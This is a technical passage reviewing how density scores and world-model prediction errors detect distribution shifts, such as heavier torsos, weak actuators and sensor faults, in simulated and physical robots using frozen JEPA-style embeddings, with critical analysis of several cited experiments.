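The positions of the centroids suggest that the five masses may not produce five clearly different shifts. In the walker's 64-dimensional space, the centroid for triple mass lies 20.6 from the normal centroid, and the one for five times the mass lies 23.3 away. The two heavy centroids are only 5.0 apart. These distances imply an angle of about 11 degrees between the two displacements, so both heavier torsos shift the embeddings in nearly the same direction. Going from triple to five times the mass doubles the added mass but increases the displacement by only 13%.

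The robot's performance levels off in the same way. The *return*, the total reward over an episode, averages 26.4 at triple mass and 26.8 at five times the mass, while a walker that is working properly scores well above 900. The walker probably fails in the same way at six and eight times the mass, and a detector that detects the failure at triple mass will detect it there too.

Distribution shift can also be easy to detect without JEPA embeddings. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector for simulated control tasks that uses only two statistics, the average over an episode and a measure of the episode's similarity to a summary of the training data. It matched or beat more complex detectors on standard benchmarks with about 600 times less computation. Zhao's AUROC of 0.99 would be more informative alongside the result of a similarly simple baseline, such as a detector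 that uses the average image over an episode.

### Below triple mass

The prediction is weakest for shifts smaller than the tested ones, and there the evidence comes from the nearest-centroid rule alone:

| Change to the walker | Average return | Nearest-centroid rule assigns to ID | TPR of the density detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torso mass × 2 | 40 | 29.8% | not reported |
| Torso mass × 3 | 26 | not reported | above 95% |
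| Torso mass × 5 | 27 | not reported | above 95% |
| Torso mass × 4, 6 and 8 | not reported | not reported | above 95% |
| Actuator gear × 0.3 | 62 | 45.7% | not reported |
| Lower friction | 935 | 98.9% | not reported |
| Joint damping × 2 | 976 | 99.6% | not reported |

With double the torso mass, the walker has already failed, but the rule treats it as normal almost a third of the time. Cutting the actuators' gear ratio to 0.3 of its usual value, which weakens the joints, also ruins the walk, and the rule treats that as normal nearly half the time. (The average return with the weaker gear is 62.5 in one of Zhao's tables and 65.2 in another.)

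Most of the windows that the rule assigned to ID must have shown a robot that wasn't walking properly. A step of good walking earns a reward of nearly 1, and an episode has 1,000 steps. A return of 40 therefore allows only about 40 steps of good walking, or 4% of the episode, and a return of 62 allows about 6%. That is too little for a period of good walking before a collapse to explain the assignments. The correction modules were active while the rule made its assignments, but they barely changed the returns.

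The table does not show that the density detector misses 29.8% of windows at double mass, because the detector and the centroid rule can give very different results. On the cheetah, the centroids for normal and triple mass are so close (the paper gives the distance as 6.9 in one place and 7.84 in another) that Zhao stopped using the centroid rule to recognise triple mass. The 16-component mixture still detected over 95% of triple-mass windows.

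The density detector would probably do better than the rule on the walker as well. With lower friction or doubled damping, where the robot walks almost normally, the rule assigned only about 1% of windows or fewer to a heavy torso, so it is more conservative than a detector that allows 5% false positives. At double mass, the windows also lie 18.7 from the normal centroid on average, compared with about 10 in the friction and damping cases, so there is a displacement to detect. However, nobody has measured the density detector's TPR in this case, and although it is probably above 70%, it may not exceed 95%.

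The return drops from over 900 at normal mass to 40 at double mass, but no result covers the masses in between. A warning would be most useful to an operator at 1.2 or 1.5 times the normal mass, when the walk may be deteriorating but the robot hasn't yet failed.

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) ran an example of the missing experiment in *OOD-RL-Bench*. They changed the dynamics of a simulated lunar lander by increasing amounts while keeping the detector the same. The AUROC rose from 0.61 for the smallest change through 0.71, 0.83 and 0.88 to 0.93 for the largest. Their detector reads the lander's state directly and measures prediction errors, so these results provide little evidence about JEPA embeddings. But testing only the largest change would have made the detector look much better than it is. For the walker, a similar series from 1.1 to 3 times the mass would show where the density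 detector stops working.

### A heavy robot or a fallen one

The detector may be responding to the walker's failure and not to its mass. This is an inference, but the returns support it.

*Residual Reward Models* (2025) sets out the walker's reward in full. At each step it is

$$\frac{3h+u}{4}\cdot\frac{5m+1}{6},$$

where $h$ is 1 at standing height and almost 0 near the ground, $u$ is 1 for a vertical torso, 0.5 for a horizontal one and 0 for an inverted one, and $m$ rises from 0 at a standstill to 1 at the target speed. A robot that stands still earns 1/6 per step, or about 167 in an episode. A robot that lies flat earns 0.125/6 per step, or about 21.

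Zhao's heavy walkers earned 26 or 27. Standing for a sixth of the episode would have earned 28, so they must have stood for less time than that. The simplest explanation is that they fell almost at once and stayed on the ground. A detector fitted to a walking robot should easily detect one lying on the floor, so the AUROC of 0.99 looks much less remarkable if it only reflects the difference between walking and fallen robots.

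The friction and damping results also fit this explanation. The robot kept walking despite the changed physics, and the nearest-centroid rule hardly reacted. But the rule reacted only some of the time to double mass and weak actuators, even though the robot failed in those cases too. Those failures may leave the robot in less unusual postures, or the embeddings may reflect something slightly different from a fall. Either way, the rule's behaviour is only indirect evidence about the density detector.

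A camera can pick up a change in body mass only through its visible effects. *IMPULSE* (Jin and Chou, 2026) studied simulated blocks that looked identical but differed in inertia, bounciness and friction, so these properties could affect the frozen V-JEPA 2 embeddings only through the blocks' motion. Information about the properties didn't help predict the embeddings at the moment of contact, but it reduced the prediction error by about 12% one second after the push began. We don't yet know whether the detector reacts only when the walker falls or also when its gait is slightly heavier.

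Mittag and colleagues point out why this problem is characteristic of control.<br>

A robot's actions determine what its camera records next, unlike in an image benchmark, where someone else supplies the images. Mittag and colleagues therefore inject faults in the dynamics while the simulation is running. The fault and the failure it causes then occur together, so separating them requires an additional control.

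One such control uses a second controller that can walk at both normal and triple mass. The detector would be refitted to that controller's walking at normal mass and then applied to its walking at triple mass. An alarm rate near 5% would mean that falling caused the original alarms, while a rate well above that would mean that the embeddings contain some information about the mass itself. An easier check is to knock over a robot of normal mass. If its windows score about as high as the heavy robot's, a fall is enough to explain the alarm, although mass could still have an additional effect.

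The cheetah's returns can't be used to determine whether it was on its feet or on its back. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) describes the cheetah's reward as proportional to forward speed, up to 10 metres per second, so a low return means only that the cheetah was slow.

### Shifts that matter and shifts that don't

A detector that responds to falls would be useful for noticing failure, even though it would measure mass poorly. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a shift as harmful if it raises a model's error rate or other measure of risk too far above its normal level. Under this kind of definition, doubling the torso mass is harmful to the walker, but doubling the damping isn't.

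A density model can't make this distinction, since it only measures how unusual an embedding is. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) criticises existing shift detectors for raising false alarms when the data change but the model still works. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that detecting a shift doesn't reveal its effect on the model. It estimates that effect by reproducing the observed change on older data with known answers.

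The nearest-centroid rule almost always assigned the harmless changes in friction and damping to ID, as it should. But it also assigned the weak actuators to ID nearly half the time, although the robot could barely move. We can't tell from the friction and damping results how the density detector would behave. A Mahalanobis distance can be large even for a small deviation if it is in a direction where normal walking hardly varies, so the detector might well raise an alarm on harmless joint damping.

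An operator who cares only about failure can instead monitor performance directly. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) trains a robot's controller with a guaranteed bound on its performance in the training conditions. Performance worse than the bound is then evidence of a shift. The method ignored changes irrelevant to the task and needed only a handful of trials with a grasping robot and a drone. It requires a measure of success after each trial, which is always available in a simulator but often unavailable in a warehouse. It also has to wait for poor performance, whereas an embedding monitor could in principle react earlier. Zhao doesn't test this, because the heavy walkers seem to fail almost immediately.

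### A different density model for each robot

The walker's detector is a single Gaussian and the cheetah's is a 16-component mixture, so the density model was chosen separately for each task, even though Zhao describes the detector as a plug-and-play module that works "without any per-task tuning".

The reason may be harmless. A running cheetah cycles through postures, and if their embeddings form a loop, the mean lies in the empty middle. A single Gaussian would then give embeddings there a low anomaly score even though they never occur in normal running, as it did with the half-open valve. An engineer could discover this from ID data alone and switch to a mixture before seeing any shift.

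If the mixture had replaced the single Gaussian because the Gaussian missed heavy cheetahs, the TPR on heavy torsos would be a poor guide to other shifts. *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021) cites earlier findings that choosing a detector with the help of shifted examples biases it towards those examples, so it avoids such tuning.

Mittag and colleagues compared eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly in their lunar lander, and no single detector was best for all of them. A kernel density estimate, which places a small bump of probability at each normal example, was best at detecting stuck actuators, with an AUROC of 0.92. Rolling statistics of the lander's recent states were best for added sensor noise, with an AUROC of 0.999. Someone who chooses the detector after seeing the anomaly can therefore make almost any monitor look better than it would in actual use.

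A table comparing both density models on both robots at the same false-positive rate would settle much of this doubt. If the single Gaussian also reaches 0.99 on the cheetah, the choice of model made no difference. If it doesn't, the next test would be to set the number of components with a rule that uses only ID fitting data, and to apply that rule unchanged to a third robot. If that worked, it would justify the "plug-and-play" label much better than two separately chosen models do.

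### Why the alarm doesn't identify the fault

Zhao found that the embeddings do little to help an operator who gets an alarm work out what has changed. The centroids of any two heavy torsos pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity between 0.95 and 0.99, while the similarity between normal and heavy centroids was at most 0.5.

The windows for each mass were also widely scattered. Their spread was up to 8.1 times the distance to the nearest other heavy centroid for the walker, and up to 4.3 times for the cheetah. The spread was always smaller than the distance to the normal centroid.

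Zhao then tried eight ways of telling the known masses (three and five times normal) from the new ones (four, six and eight times):

- Gaussian mixtures fitted to all the data together, with three or eight components
- a separate mixture for each known condition
- the Mahalanobis distance
- nearest-neighbour distances, using 10 or 50 neighbours
- an isolation forest, which looks for points that a few random cuts can separate from the rest
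- a one-class SVM

The AUROCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.67, close to chance. Zhao concludes that the encoder, and not the choice of algorithm, is the obstacle.

The nearest-centroid rule had no category for weak actuators, so it assigned 54.3% of the windows with this fault to triple torso mass. A technician who trusted this assignment would look for extra weight on the robot when the fault was in its actuators. On average, the windows with weak actuators were almost equally far from the normal and triple-mass centroids, at 16.65 and 16.66.

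The evidence that the encoder causes the failure is weaker than it looks. All eight methods estimate densities or distances, and none learns directly what distinguishes one mass from another, although fitting a separate mixture to each known condition does use recordings sorted by mass. The task also suits such methods poorly, because a density model that covers three and five times the original mass will naturally cover four times as well. Its failure to detect that mass as new is therefore partly expected.

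Two conditions can overlap heavily in single windows and still be easy to separate over an episode, so a spread of 8.1 does not rule out a diagnosis either. If the spread is the typical distance between a window and its own centroid, and is equal in all 64 directions, then the standard deviation along the line joining two centroids is only $8.1/\sqrt{64}$, or about 1.0, times the gap between them. A classifier using this line would have an AUROC of about 0.76 on single windows, and averaging 20 independent windows would raise it to about 0.999. These figures are only an illustration, because real embeddings vary more in some directions than in others and neighbouring windows are far from independent.

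A more decisive test would be to train a simple model on labelled recordings to estimate the mass from the frozen embeddings, then try it on new episodes. Tan, Xu and colleagues did this in *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026), using a different simulation in which a robot finger pushes objects that look the same but differ in mass, drag and stiffness. They scored the estimates with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for always guessing the average. A linear model using embeddings from a JEPA trained on images alone had an $R^2$ of only 0.13 for mass and 0.07 for drag.

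Part of the shortfall may arise because the sensors didn't record enough to determine the answer. Tan and colleagues checked this by training a separate network directly on the sensor data. A linear model predicted drag with an $R^2$ of 0.12 from the embeddings of a JEPA that had images, touch and finger position as both inputs and targets, while the separate network reached 0.41 on the same windows. So the sensor data contained a fair amount of information about drag that the linear model couldn't recover from the embeddings. This supports Zhao's suspicion about the encoder, though the environment and JEPA were different.

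Their experiments also suggest a remedy. Stiffness remained unreadable when the world model received touch readings only as an input, but the $R^2$ rose to between 0.43 and 0.50 when the model had to predict those readings. Predicting up to 16 steps ahead instead of one also made an object's velocity much easier to read. An encoder trained with such targets might support a better diagnosis, even if the operator still freezes it afterwards.

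Another approach is to make the physics an explicit part of the model. *Semigroup-JEPA* (2026) gives the predictor the strength of gravity as an input, and its forecasts stay accurate over long periods at gravity values outside the training range. This requires knowing the gravity in advance, which is what a monitor has to find out. A monitor could perhaps run the model with several candidate values and see which forecast fits best, but this is only a proposal.

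A robot can also run physical tests. Jin and Chou had a robot give a block three test pushes, then estimated the block's inertia, bounciness and friction from how it moved. They based the estimates on noisy position measurements and a known model of contact, not on the V-JEPA 2 embeddings. A walker might similarly make a short standard movement, such as bending both knees, at the start of each work shift. This would put it in familiar postures and make differences in weight or motor strength easier to compare.

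### From an alarm to a better action

Zhao built the detector to improve the robot's control, but that went badly. A walker's action is six numbers, one for each joint. The Mahalanobis distance is a single number that grows as the situation becomes less familiar, and it doesn't determine which joint should push harder or by how much. Penalizing unfamiliar states still left the planner with no better action to choose.

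Applying one learned correction everywhere lowered the return on normal walking by about 410 points. The final design instead adds a small correction module for each known mass and leaves the controller unchanged when the nearest-centroid rule returns ID. Zhao trained these modules on pairs of actions, one from a more successful stretch of a run and one from a less successful stretch.

At three and five times the normal mass, the modules raised the return by 5 to 8 points, and the gains were statistically clear over 30 paired episodes. But the return without the modules was only about 26, so the corrected robot still scores below 36, compared with 167 for standing still, and is almost certainly still on the ground. With weak actuators, a module trained for that fault lowered the return by about 17 points, though this result was only marginally significant.

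These gains may not have depended on knowing which shift had occurred, since choosing the correction modules at random also gave what Zhao calls surprisingly competitive results on the heavy torsos. By contrast, the actuator monitor of Li and colleagues could restore most of the lost performance in block pushing because it estimated the distortion itself, and a 10-degree rotation of a command can be undone by rotating it back. A torso with triple the mass may need a different way of walking, and perhaps stronger motors.

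## Experiments comparing density scores with a world model's prediction error

An operator can use a density model to check whether an embedding is unusual, and can also use a world model to check whether the world changed as predicted. The gap between the predicted and observed embeddings is the prediction error, or *surprise*. Zhao's detector uses only density, while ACTUS relies on prediction errors.

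Density and surprise are two parts of the same probability. For an embedding $z_t$, an action $a_t$ and the next embedding $z_{t+1}$,

$$-\log p(z_t,a_t,z_{t+1}) = -\log p(z_t,a_t)\; -\log p(z_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t).$$

The first term on the right is large when the situation is rare, and the second is large when the outcome is rare for that situation. If the prediction errors $r$ follow a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma_r$, the second term is $\tfrac12 r^\top\Sigma_r^{-1}r$ plus a constant. The natural surprise score is then also a Mahalanobis distance, computed on the errors instead of the embeddings. Many monitors instead use the plain squared error, which treats every direction as equally predictable.

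Suppose the embedding is a single number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in normal operation. Each action changes it by the commanded amount, with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.1:

| Case | Start | Command | Result | Distance from the normal mean | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal step | 0.5 | +0.5 | 1.05 | 1.05 SD | 0.5 SD |
| Familiar scene, wrong dynamics | 0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | 0 SD | 10 SD |
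| Strange scene, easy to predict | 6 | 0 | 6.05 | 6.05 SD | 0.5 SD |

Suliga and colleagues tested a box with a hidden weight, which is probably a real case of wrong dynamics in a familiar scene. Each image of the turning box might look normal, but the box turns the wrong way when pushed. A walker lying motionless on the floor is strange but easy to predict, because the next image is almost the same as the last one.

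The last row of the table holds only if the predictor still works at 6. A neural network trained only on values near 0 might predict badly there, and the surprise score would then also detect the strange scene, but an operator can't rely on that.

The difference is also smaller for an encoder like Zhao's, which takes a short window of images and can represent movement. A density model on those embeddings might detect a box that spins oddly. But without the command as an input, it can't distinguish a robot that was told to stop from one that jammed.

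### Surprise fades when a change persists

Maes and colleagues measured LeWorldModel's prediction error in the same three simulated tasks that Li and colleagues used for ACTUS. Partway through a run, they either changed an object's colour or teleported objects to random positions. Teleporting objects raised the prediction error significantly in all three tasks (p < 0.01). Changing the colour raised it less, and the increase wasn't statistically significant.

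A density model of single images would probably miss many teleportations, because the object often lands somewhere it could have been anyway. This is a guess, since the team didn't compare surprise with a density model. They tested whether the average error rose, which doesn't show what share of events an alarm would catch at a fixed false-positive rate.

The encoder may still represent colour, despite the weak response to it. Nazirjonov and colleagues found that changing the appearance of objects ruined planning with LeWorldModel, so appearance must affect its embeddings somehow.

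How long a change lasts matters too. Take a slowly varying embedding that follows

$$z_{t+1} = 0.95\,z_t + \varepsilon_t$$

and has a standard deviation of 1. The noise $\varepsilon_t$ then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-0.95^2}$, or about 0.31. Now a fault adds 3 to every embedding from some moment on. At the first shifted image, the prediction error jumps by 3, which is 9.6 times its normal standard deviation. At the next image, the predictor starts from an embedding that already contains the shift, so the error is off by only $3 - 0.95\times 3 = 0.15$, or about half a standard deviation. The embedding itself stays 3 standard deviations from its usual position for as long as the fault lasts.

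Prediction error suits sudden events, such as a collision or a dropped object, while density suits lasting changes, such as a tilted camera. If the camera tilted before the operator switched the monitor on, there is no sudden change for prediction error to detect. A lasting change in dynamics, however, can cause new prediction errors with every action.

### A fault hidden in an average

*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2026) used prediction errors to decide when a robot should start learning again. Its world model is DreamerV3, which learns to reconstruct its observations, unlike a JEPA. The model forecasts 15 steps ahead, and the first score is the absolute error averaged over those steps and all the observed variables. The second score is the error in the predicted reward. When either score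 is more than three standard deviations from its rolling mean, the robot retrains both the world model and the controller.

They first halved the gear ratio of a random joint on the simulated walker. The error in predicted reward rose quickly as the walker lost its balance. The observation error varied a lot between runs because some walkers were almost unaffected. They then cut the speed of three actuators in one leg of a simulated four-legged robot to a third, and the monitor again triggered retraining.

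The third robot was a physical one-tenth-scale car. When its controller was moved from the simulator to the lab, the observation error surged immediately and the reward fell soon afterwards. This order is useful to an operator because the warning comes before the loss of performance.

The researchers then put socks on the car's rear wheels. The car slipped and sometimes spun out in corners, and its reward fell by about 20%, but the average observation error barely changed. The error for angular velocity had a clear peak in the logs for individual variables, but averaging hid it. Average pooling can hide a loose bolt in the same way. If 20 variables usually have equal errors and one triples, the average error rises by only 10%.

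Separate thresholds for each variable would have made the slipping easier to detect, but would also have made false alarms more likely. Even the existing threshold may be too loose for continuous use. A normally distributed score is more than three standard deviations from its mean in 0.27% of checks. The car ran at 20 steps per second, so independent scores would cause a false alarm about every 18 seconds. Real scores overlap in time, so their false alarms would come in clusters. Domberg and Schildbach don't report a false-positive rate or a detection rate, and they didn't try a density model.

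### Mahalanobis distance against prediction error

Ho and colleagues compared the Mahalanobis distance with a world model's prediction error on their gauge-reading robot. The monitor had to sort videos into successes, known kinds of failure, and anomalies. The Mahalanobis distance detected 100% of the anomalies at every threshold they tried. It also separated the groups cleanly, whereas the groups overlapped on most of the other scores.

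They nonetheless found prediction error in the embedding space more reliable. With the threshold at the 90th percentile, it classified about 91% of videos correctly across the three classes. They judged the Mahalanobis distance prone to overfitting the calibration set. Pixel reconstruction error and the cosine difference between embeddings did worst.

Catching 100% of the anomalies means little without the false-positive rate, because a detector that flagged every video would do the same. The clean separation suggests that the Mahalanobis scores ranked the videos well and that the problem was the threshold. Rippel and colleagues had a similar problem with the chi-square threshold. The covariance may have overfitted the few dozen videos used to estimate it, so that new normal videos scored too high. If so, shrinkage and a separate calibration set might have helped, and the experiment is weak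 evidence that prediction error is the better score.

### A two-armed robot that drops cables

Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, compared more scores, but not a Mahalanobis distance or a GMM. Their robot plugs in cables in a data centre, and its main failure is dropping a cable. The monitor uses frozen embeddings from the Cosmos Tokenizer, NVIDIA's image compressor. A small transformer with about 570,000 trainable parameters uses recent embeddings, joint readings and actions to predict a mean and a standard deviation for each number in the next embedding.

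This gives two scores. One is the prediction error. The other, which the team calls *uncertainty*, is the average of the predicted standard deviations. They trained the model only on successful runs, smoothed each score over time, and took its highest value in each run. They set the threshold at the 85th percentile of those maxima on held-out successful runs, and repeated the split 32 times:

| Score | Successful runs passed | Failures caught | Overall accuracy |
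|---|---|---|---|
| World-model uncertainty | 87.9% | 95.1% | 92.0% |
| Density from a flow model | 86.8% | 91.3% | 89.3% |
| World-model prediction error | 88.3% | 87.5% | 87.9% |
| Distance to the nearest normal embedding | 80.7% | 55.2% | 66.4% |
| Autoencoder reconstruction error | 80.6% | 45.8% | 61.0% |
| PCA and two clusters | 66.9% | 34.4% | 48.6% |
| Smoothness of movement | 64.7% | 25.3% | 42.6% |
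| Random numbers | 55.3% | 25.7% | 38.7% |

The top three scores are practically tied. Each test had only seven successful runs and nine failures, so one failure accounts for 11 percentage points. The 3.8-point gap between uncertainty and the flow model is about a third of that.

The calibration also worked unevenly. Even with random scores, most successful runs should pass, because the threshold was set from random scores on similar runs, but only 55.3% did. Ward and colleagues suspect the set of successful runs was too small. The methods in the lower rows have higher false-positive rates than the top three and still catch fewer failures.

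The weak results for distance-based scores don't rule out a Mahalanobis detector. The nearest-neighbour score used an autoencoder trained for this task, so both its encoder and its scoring rule differed. The clustering method fitted one cluster to normal data and one to failures, then scored each sample by its distance to the *nearest* centre. A typical failure would get a low score because it lies close to the failure centre.

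The winning score also may not measure surprise, because the model computes its uncertainty from past images, joint readings and actions, before the next image arrives. The score can therefore be high only if something about that history, such as its unfamiliarity, makes the future hard to predict. This makes it closer to a density score, though a network's predicted standard deviation doesn't have to grow on unfamiliar inputs.

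In one failed run, the uncertainty was low while the grippers were empty and rose as the robot tried to unplug a cable that was already in place. The rise came before the cable fell. Once the dropped cable was out of view, the uncertainty returned to normal, even though the job had failed. Aborted attempts to grab a cable weren't failures, but they also raised the uncertainty, probably because they were rare in the training data. Using the maximum uncertainty so far in the run keeps the score high after a failure, but it also keeps the score high after a harmless aborted grab.

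Ward and colleagues also tested uncertainty on a simulated block-pushing task, with 512 normal runs and 512 runs for each of four changes: an orange block, a green block, half the usual friction, and no friction. Uncertainty scores were generally higher for all four changes than for normal runs. This is one of the few tests of one monitor on both appearance and dynamics shifts, but they show only score distributions and give no detection rates for each change.

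### One encoder with four scoring rules

The comparison on the cable robot mixes differences between encoders with differences between scores. A study of a small nuclear reactor in *GURU* keeps the encoder fixed. The team trained a JEPA on normal reactor readings, froze it, and then injected three kinds of disturbance: false temperature readings, changes in heat removal, and oscillating power. They tried four scoring rules:

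- how far the embedding drifted
- the prediction error in the embedding space
- the largest prediction error over several crops of the data
- the distance to the nearest normal embeddings

The nearest-neighbour distance gave the best balance between detecting disturbances and avoiding false alarms during normal operation, and it performed consistently across fault types. The team concluded that the same encoder gives markedly different results depending on the scoring rule, the set of normal examples and the threshold. Someone who tested only the prediction error might have blamed the encoder for poor results that were partly due to the scoring rule.

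The result fits the calculation for lasting changes. When a temperature sensor starts reading 20 degrees too high, the wrong readings soon become part of the predictor's input and the error shrinks, while the embedding stays far from the normal ones. But *GURU* doesn't test this explanation or compare the nearest-neighbour distance with a Mahalanobis distance or a GMM on the same embeddings.

The study was a self-described sanity check that used artificial disturbances. Classical detectors that didn't use the JEPA also caught many of these disturbances, especially when a fault directly changed a measured value. The team's plans for a reactor controller still rely on prediction error to decide when to distrust the learned model, although their own comparison suggests adding a nearest-neighbour score.

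### Predicting failure when nothing looks unusual

Walker, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2026), in *Behavioral Monitoring of JEPA World Models with Jacobian Centroids*, monitored LeWorldModel while it planned. Their *centroids* have nothing to do with the cluster centres in Zhao's routing rule. For a block $g$ inside the network with input $x$, the centroid is

$$c = J_g(x)^\top \mathbf 1,$$

where $J_g(x)$ is the Jacobian matrix and $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. It is the gradient of the sum of the block's outputs, so it describes how the block responds to small changes in its input. Two embeddings can be close together and still have different centroids if the block treats them differently.

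The centroid score compares the predictor's centroids at the predicted next embedding and at the one it then observes. Walker and colleagues compared it with the ordinary prediction error, measured by cosine similarity. They also tested a score closer to density, which measures how badly a combination of typical patterns from 2,000 expert runs reconstructs the network's current activations. A fourth score is simply the predicted distance from the goal at the end of the plan. The table gives the AUROC for separating failed episodes from successful ones:

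| Score | Block pushing, near goal | Two rooms, near goal | Block pushing, far goal | Two rooms, far goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to typical activations | 0.592 | 0.700 | 0.632 | 0.776 |
| Prediction error, embeddings | 0.876 | 0.756 | 0.910 | 0.817 |
| Prediction error, centroids | 0.863 | 0.910 | 0.914 | 0.913 |
| Predicted distance from goal | 0.782 | 0.971 | 0.947 | 0.945 |

Prediction error outperforms the density-like score in every case, but the comparison favours prediction error. The shift consists of placing the goal 75 steps away instead of 25, which lowers success from 88.0% to 18.8% in block pushing and from 84.4% to 34.8% in the two-room task. The block, the floor and the physics are unchanged. A robot can fail to reach a distant goal without entering an unusual state, so a density score has little to detect.

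The study describes its centroid methods as better distribution-shift detectors than the baselines, but these AUROCs measure how well a score separates failures from successes within each condition. Detecting the shift itself would require testing whether the scores separate near goals from far ones, or normal physics from changed physics. The study also did not include a Mahalanobis distance or a GMM.

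The centroids helped most in the two-room task, where they raised the AUROC from 0.756 to 0.910 with near goals. In block pushing they made almost no difference. With far goals, the predicted distance from the goal did better than either kind of prediction error, and it needs no Jacobians. This simple score is a strong alternative for an operator who mainly wants to know whether a plan will work.

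### Running both scores

Only Ho and colleagues tested a Mahalanobis distance directly against prediction error, and none of these experiments included a GMM. The rest of the evidence comes from other density scores:

| Study | Closest thing to a density score | Better score | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Mahalanobis distance | Mahalanobis for anomalies, prediction error for all three classes | Possible overfitting to the calibration set |
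| Ward and colleagues | Flow model | Practically tied | 16 test runs |
| *GURU* | Nearest-neighbour distance | Nearest-neighbour distance | Artificial disturbances |
| Walker and colleagues | Fit to typical activations | Prediction error | Only the goal changed |

Which score performs better depends on the task, as the one-number example suggests. An operator can also run both scores, each with a false-positive rate of 2.5%. The chance that at least one raises a false alarm is then at most 5%, however strongly the two depend on each other. For a normally distributed score that can deviate in either direction, this raises the threshold from 1.96 to 2.24 standard deviations. The small loss of sensitivity is worthwhile if the two scores detect different faults, but not if they always respond together.

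A fair test would use one frozen encoder, fit both a Mahalanobis distance and a GMM to its embeddings, and compare them with the covariance-weighted prediction error at the same false-positive rate. It would need at least one lasting appearance shift, one sudden event and one change in dynamics that leaves each image looking normal.

### Scoring a state before the robot reaches it

Prediction error can be computed only after the robot has acted, because it requires the observed outcome. A density score can also be computed for a predicted embedding, so a planner can use it to avoid unfamiliar states.

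Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, did this with DINO-WM. They trained a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an input and then reconstructs it, on embeddings of the images used to train the world model. It should reconstruct familiar embeddings well and unfamiliar ones badly. The planner adds this reconstruction error to its usual cost:

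$$L = L_{\text{goal}} + w\sum_i L_{\text{rec}}(\hat z_i),$$

where $L_{\text{goal}}$ is the distance to the goal, the $\hat z_i$ are the predicted embeddings and $w$ sets the weight of novelty. The idea is to keep the planner from exploiting states where the world model is unreliable.

They tested it on simulated grains, rope and cloth, with deliberately small training sets. Performance is the distance between the final and desired shapes, so lower is better:

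| Task | $w=0$ (plain DINO-WM) | $w=0.125$ | $w=0.25$ | $w=0.375$ | $w=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grains | 0.391 | 0.422 | 0.362 | 0.366 | 0.388 |
| Rope | 1.394 | 1.014 | 1.146 | 1.168 | 1.297 |
| Cloth | 9.228 | 7.401 | 5.372 | 8.246 | 6.109 |

With the best weight for each task, the distance fell by 7% for grains, 27% for rope and 42% for cloth. Choosing the weight after seeing these results exaggerates the gain, and each figure averages only five scenes. The cloth results go up and down as the weight changes, which looks like noise. Still, a single weight of 0.25 improved all three tasks.

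This is evidence that unfamiliar embeddings lead to poor plans, but it doesn't show how well the VAE would detect distribution shift. Jing and Boularias report no AUROC, and they didn't try a Mahalanobis distance or a GMM in place of the VAE. Either would take less computation in a planner that considers many action sequences.

Walker and colleagues also used a centroid score to intervene before the robot moves. At the first planning step, the score flagged 29% of the block-pushing episodes with far goals, all of which would have failed. Giving those episodes a nearer goal raised the overall success rate from 18.8% to 26.4%. Part of this gain came from making the task easier, since giving nearer goals to the same number of randomly chosen episodes raised the rate to 22.8%. In the two-room task, success rose from 34.8% to 48.0%, compared with 38.4% when the episodes were chosen at random.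 The team set the thresholds using only near-goal episodes, where the false-alarm rate was zero for block pushing and 1% for the two-room task.

### Discarding observations that are surprising

In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025) used surprise to decide which sensors a robot should ignore. DreamerV3 produces one distribution over its internal state before it uses the new observation and another afterwards. Their surprise score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, which measures how much the observation changed the model's estimate. In driving and robot simulators, the score grew as the team added more noise.

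When several sensors are available, the method looks for the combination with the least surprise and feeds only those sensors to the controller. The world model must be trained with randomly missing sensors, since otherwise a missing sensor would itself be surprising. In the driving simulator CARLA, the method performed better than the unmodified controller when up to five sensors failed and at least one still worked.

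Delayed images were a harder case, and performance fell almost steadily as the delay grew. An image from a second ago is still normal, so a density model of single images would have no basis for rejecting it.

When the robot had only one camera, Zollicoffer and colleagues used a different score, the model's error in reconstructing each image without any history. The robot rejects an image if this error is more than five standard deviations above normal. Because the score doesn't use history, it is closer to a density score than to surprise. After rejecting an image, the robot relies on the world model's forecast until an acceptable image arrives. For Cosmos, a world model that generates video, they also tested a version that compares each frame with a prediction from the previous frame. Rejecting corrupted frames raised the average quality of Cosmos's videos from 0.755 to 0.810.

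Ignoring a surprising observation makes sense if the camera is faulty but could be dangerous if the physics has changed. When a car starts to slide on ice, its camera images are surprising but correct, and a controller that discards them would keep using forecasts for a dry road. The controller therefore needs to distinguish bad sensors from changed dynamics before it acts on an alarm. The experiments tested only bad sensors. They measured driving performance and video quality, but reported no detection rates and included no Mahalanobis or GMM baseline.

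### How noise and blur affect frozen V-JEPA 2

A detector needs embeddings that change when something is wrong, but this sensitivity can also cause false alarms when nothing important has changed. Yeom, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide indirect evidence of how sensitive frozen V-JEPA 2 embeddings are in *What Makes Video World Model Latents Action-Relevant*. They trained a small network to recover a simulated robot arm's actions from embeddings of clean video, then tested it on noisy and blurred video.

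On clean video from four new tasks, the $R^2$ was 0.40. It fell to −1.18 with strong noise and −4.66 with strong blur. A negative $R^2$ means the predictions are worse than always guessing the average action. Since $1-R^2$ is the squared error relative to the variance of the actions, the squared error grew about 3.6 times with noise and 9.4 times with blur. The small network's predictions depend only on the embeddings, so the embeddings must have moved considerably in at least some of the directions it uses.

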